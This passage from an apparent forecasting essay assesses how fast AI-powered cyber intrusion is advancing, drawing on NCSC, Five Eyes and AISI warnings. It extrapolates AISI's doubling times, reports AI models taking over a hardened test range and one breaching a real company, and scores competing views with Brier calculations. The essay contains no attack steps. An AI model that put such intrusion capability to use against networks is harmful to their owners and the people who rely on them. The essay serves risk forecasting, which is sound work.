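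The NCSC has since published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the agency also forecast that by 2028 a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would "highly likely" hit the country's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) gives the deadline as two years, but "by 2028" could also mean the beginning or the end of that year. If the probability is 85% by the end of 2028 and the monthly risk is constant, it is only 64% by the beginning:

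1 − 0.15^(14/26) ≈ 0.64.

"AI-powered malware" is ambiguous too, since it could mean malware that a model wrote or malware that calls a model while running. Malware can fit either meaning even if the victim is poorly defended or the attack fails.

Two other forecasts for 2028 are vaguer. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that China, Russia and other states are highly likely to "routinely use" AI in cyber operations for geopolitical goals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that attackers are likely to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale". Both forecasts need a threshold, such as a number of documented campaigns.

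The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Constantin gives three possible baselines for the year to August 2026: 1,831 reports of attacks, 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's support and 80 that it rated nationally significant. Reports could rise just because more victims came forward, so the number of nationally significant incidents is the better baseline, provided the NCSC doesn't change how it defines them.

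### "Not years" and a revised doubling time

The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of their cyber agencies wrote that frontier AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

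The agencies did not specify what event would count as the transformation, how likely it was or how many months it would take, and journalists interpreted their statement differently. CyberScoop took it to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* took it to mean that AI might overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses within months. The first interpretation could turn out true and the second false, because a model could be on sale to everyone and still fail against a competent security team.

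In the months since, software makers have issued patches at record rates and AI models have taken over Zero Energy. But Martin reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, and the NCSC announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks only later that month. The agencies also predicted that AI would exceed the industry's expectations. AISI's surprise at the Zero Energy result is consistent with that, although AISI is not part of the industry. Most of this supports the warning's general direction, but the warning can't be given a Brier score.

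AISI's doubling times are easier to check. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, but many readers will extrapolate it. Over a year, the time horizon grows to 2.8 times its length if it doubles every 8 months, and to 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Both extrapolations were soon far too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If it was on the trend, the best model of early April 2026 should have had a horizon of 28 minutes at the slower rate or 40 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview instead solved every task of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI had also re-estimated the doubling time with single models left out, but even the shortest result, 4.1 months, gives a horizon of 46 minutes. A forecast interval has to be much wider than the range of these estimates, because they reflect uncertainty about the past trend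 and leave out the chance of a sudden departure from it.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were likely out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. That includes the NCSC's own assessment from May 2025.

### Two opposite errors

Some readers take the lack of testing against defenders to mean that AI cannot beat them. The best argument for this view is that a security team has advantages that cannot appear on a test range without defenders. The NCSC wrote in its annual review, which Martin quotes, that defenders own or operate the environment, can monitor and change it, and can define what counts as acceptable behaviour. They can therefore change the environment while an intruder is attacking it. The weak evasion results and the noisy behaviour of agents in real attacks also support this view.

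These are good reasons to expect a lower success rate, but not a rate of zero. In April 2026, nobody had published a test of an AI model on a hardened range like Zero Energy. Anyone who concluded then that models could not take over such a range was wrong by December, and possibly by September.

Other readers take success on a range to mean that a model can break into anything. They can cite agreement between different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, lists five independent sets of tests in which current models find flaws in real software or break into realistic systems, and one model has broken into a real company. Defenders may also be slow to use AI. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues, in Martin's account, that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it works, while a mistake by a defender's tool can take down the systems the tool was meant to protect. A person therefore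 has to approve each defensive action, which may let a fast attacker finish first.

But the five sets of tests mainly measure whether models can find and exploit flaws. Even if their results agree closely, they can't show how often a model would succeed while a competent team was trying to stop it. Chismon's argument is a reason to expect that some teams, but not all, would be too slow.

In effect, the first group forecasts a 0% chance of success per attempt and the second forecasts 100%, while the earlier estimate for a randomly chosen network with a security team was 20%. If two of ten attempts succeed, the two groups' average Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.20 and 0.80, and the 20% forecast scores 0.16. If five succeed, both groups score 0.50 and the 20% forecast scores 0.34. While successes are rare, "AI can't do it" scores almost as well as a careful estimate, so its good record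 so far is weak support for continuing to believe it.
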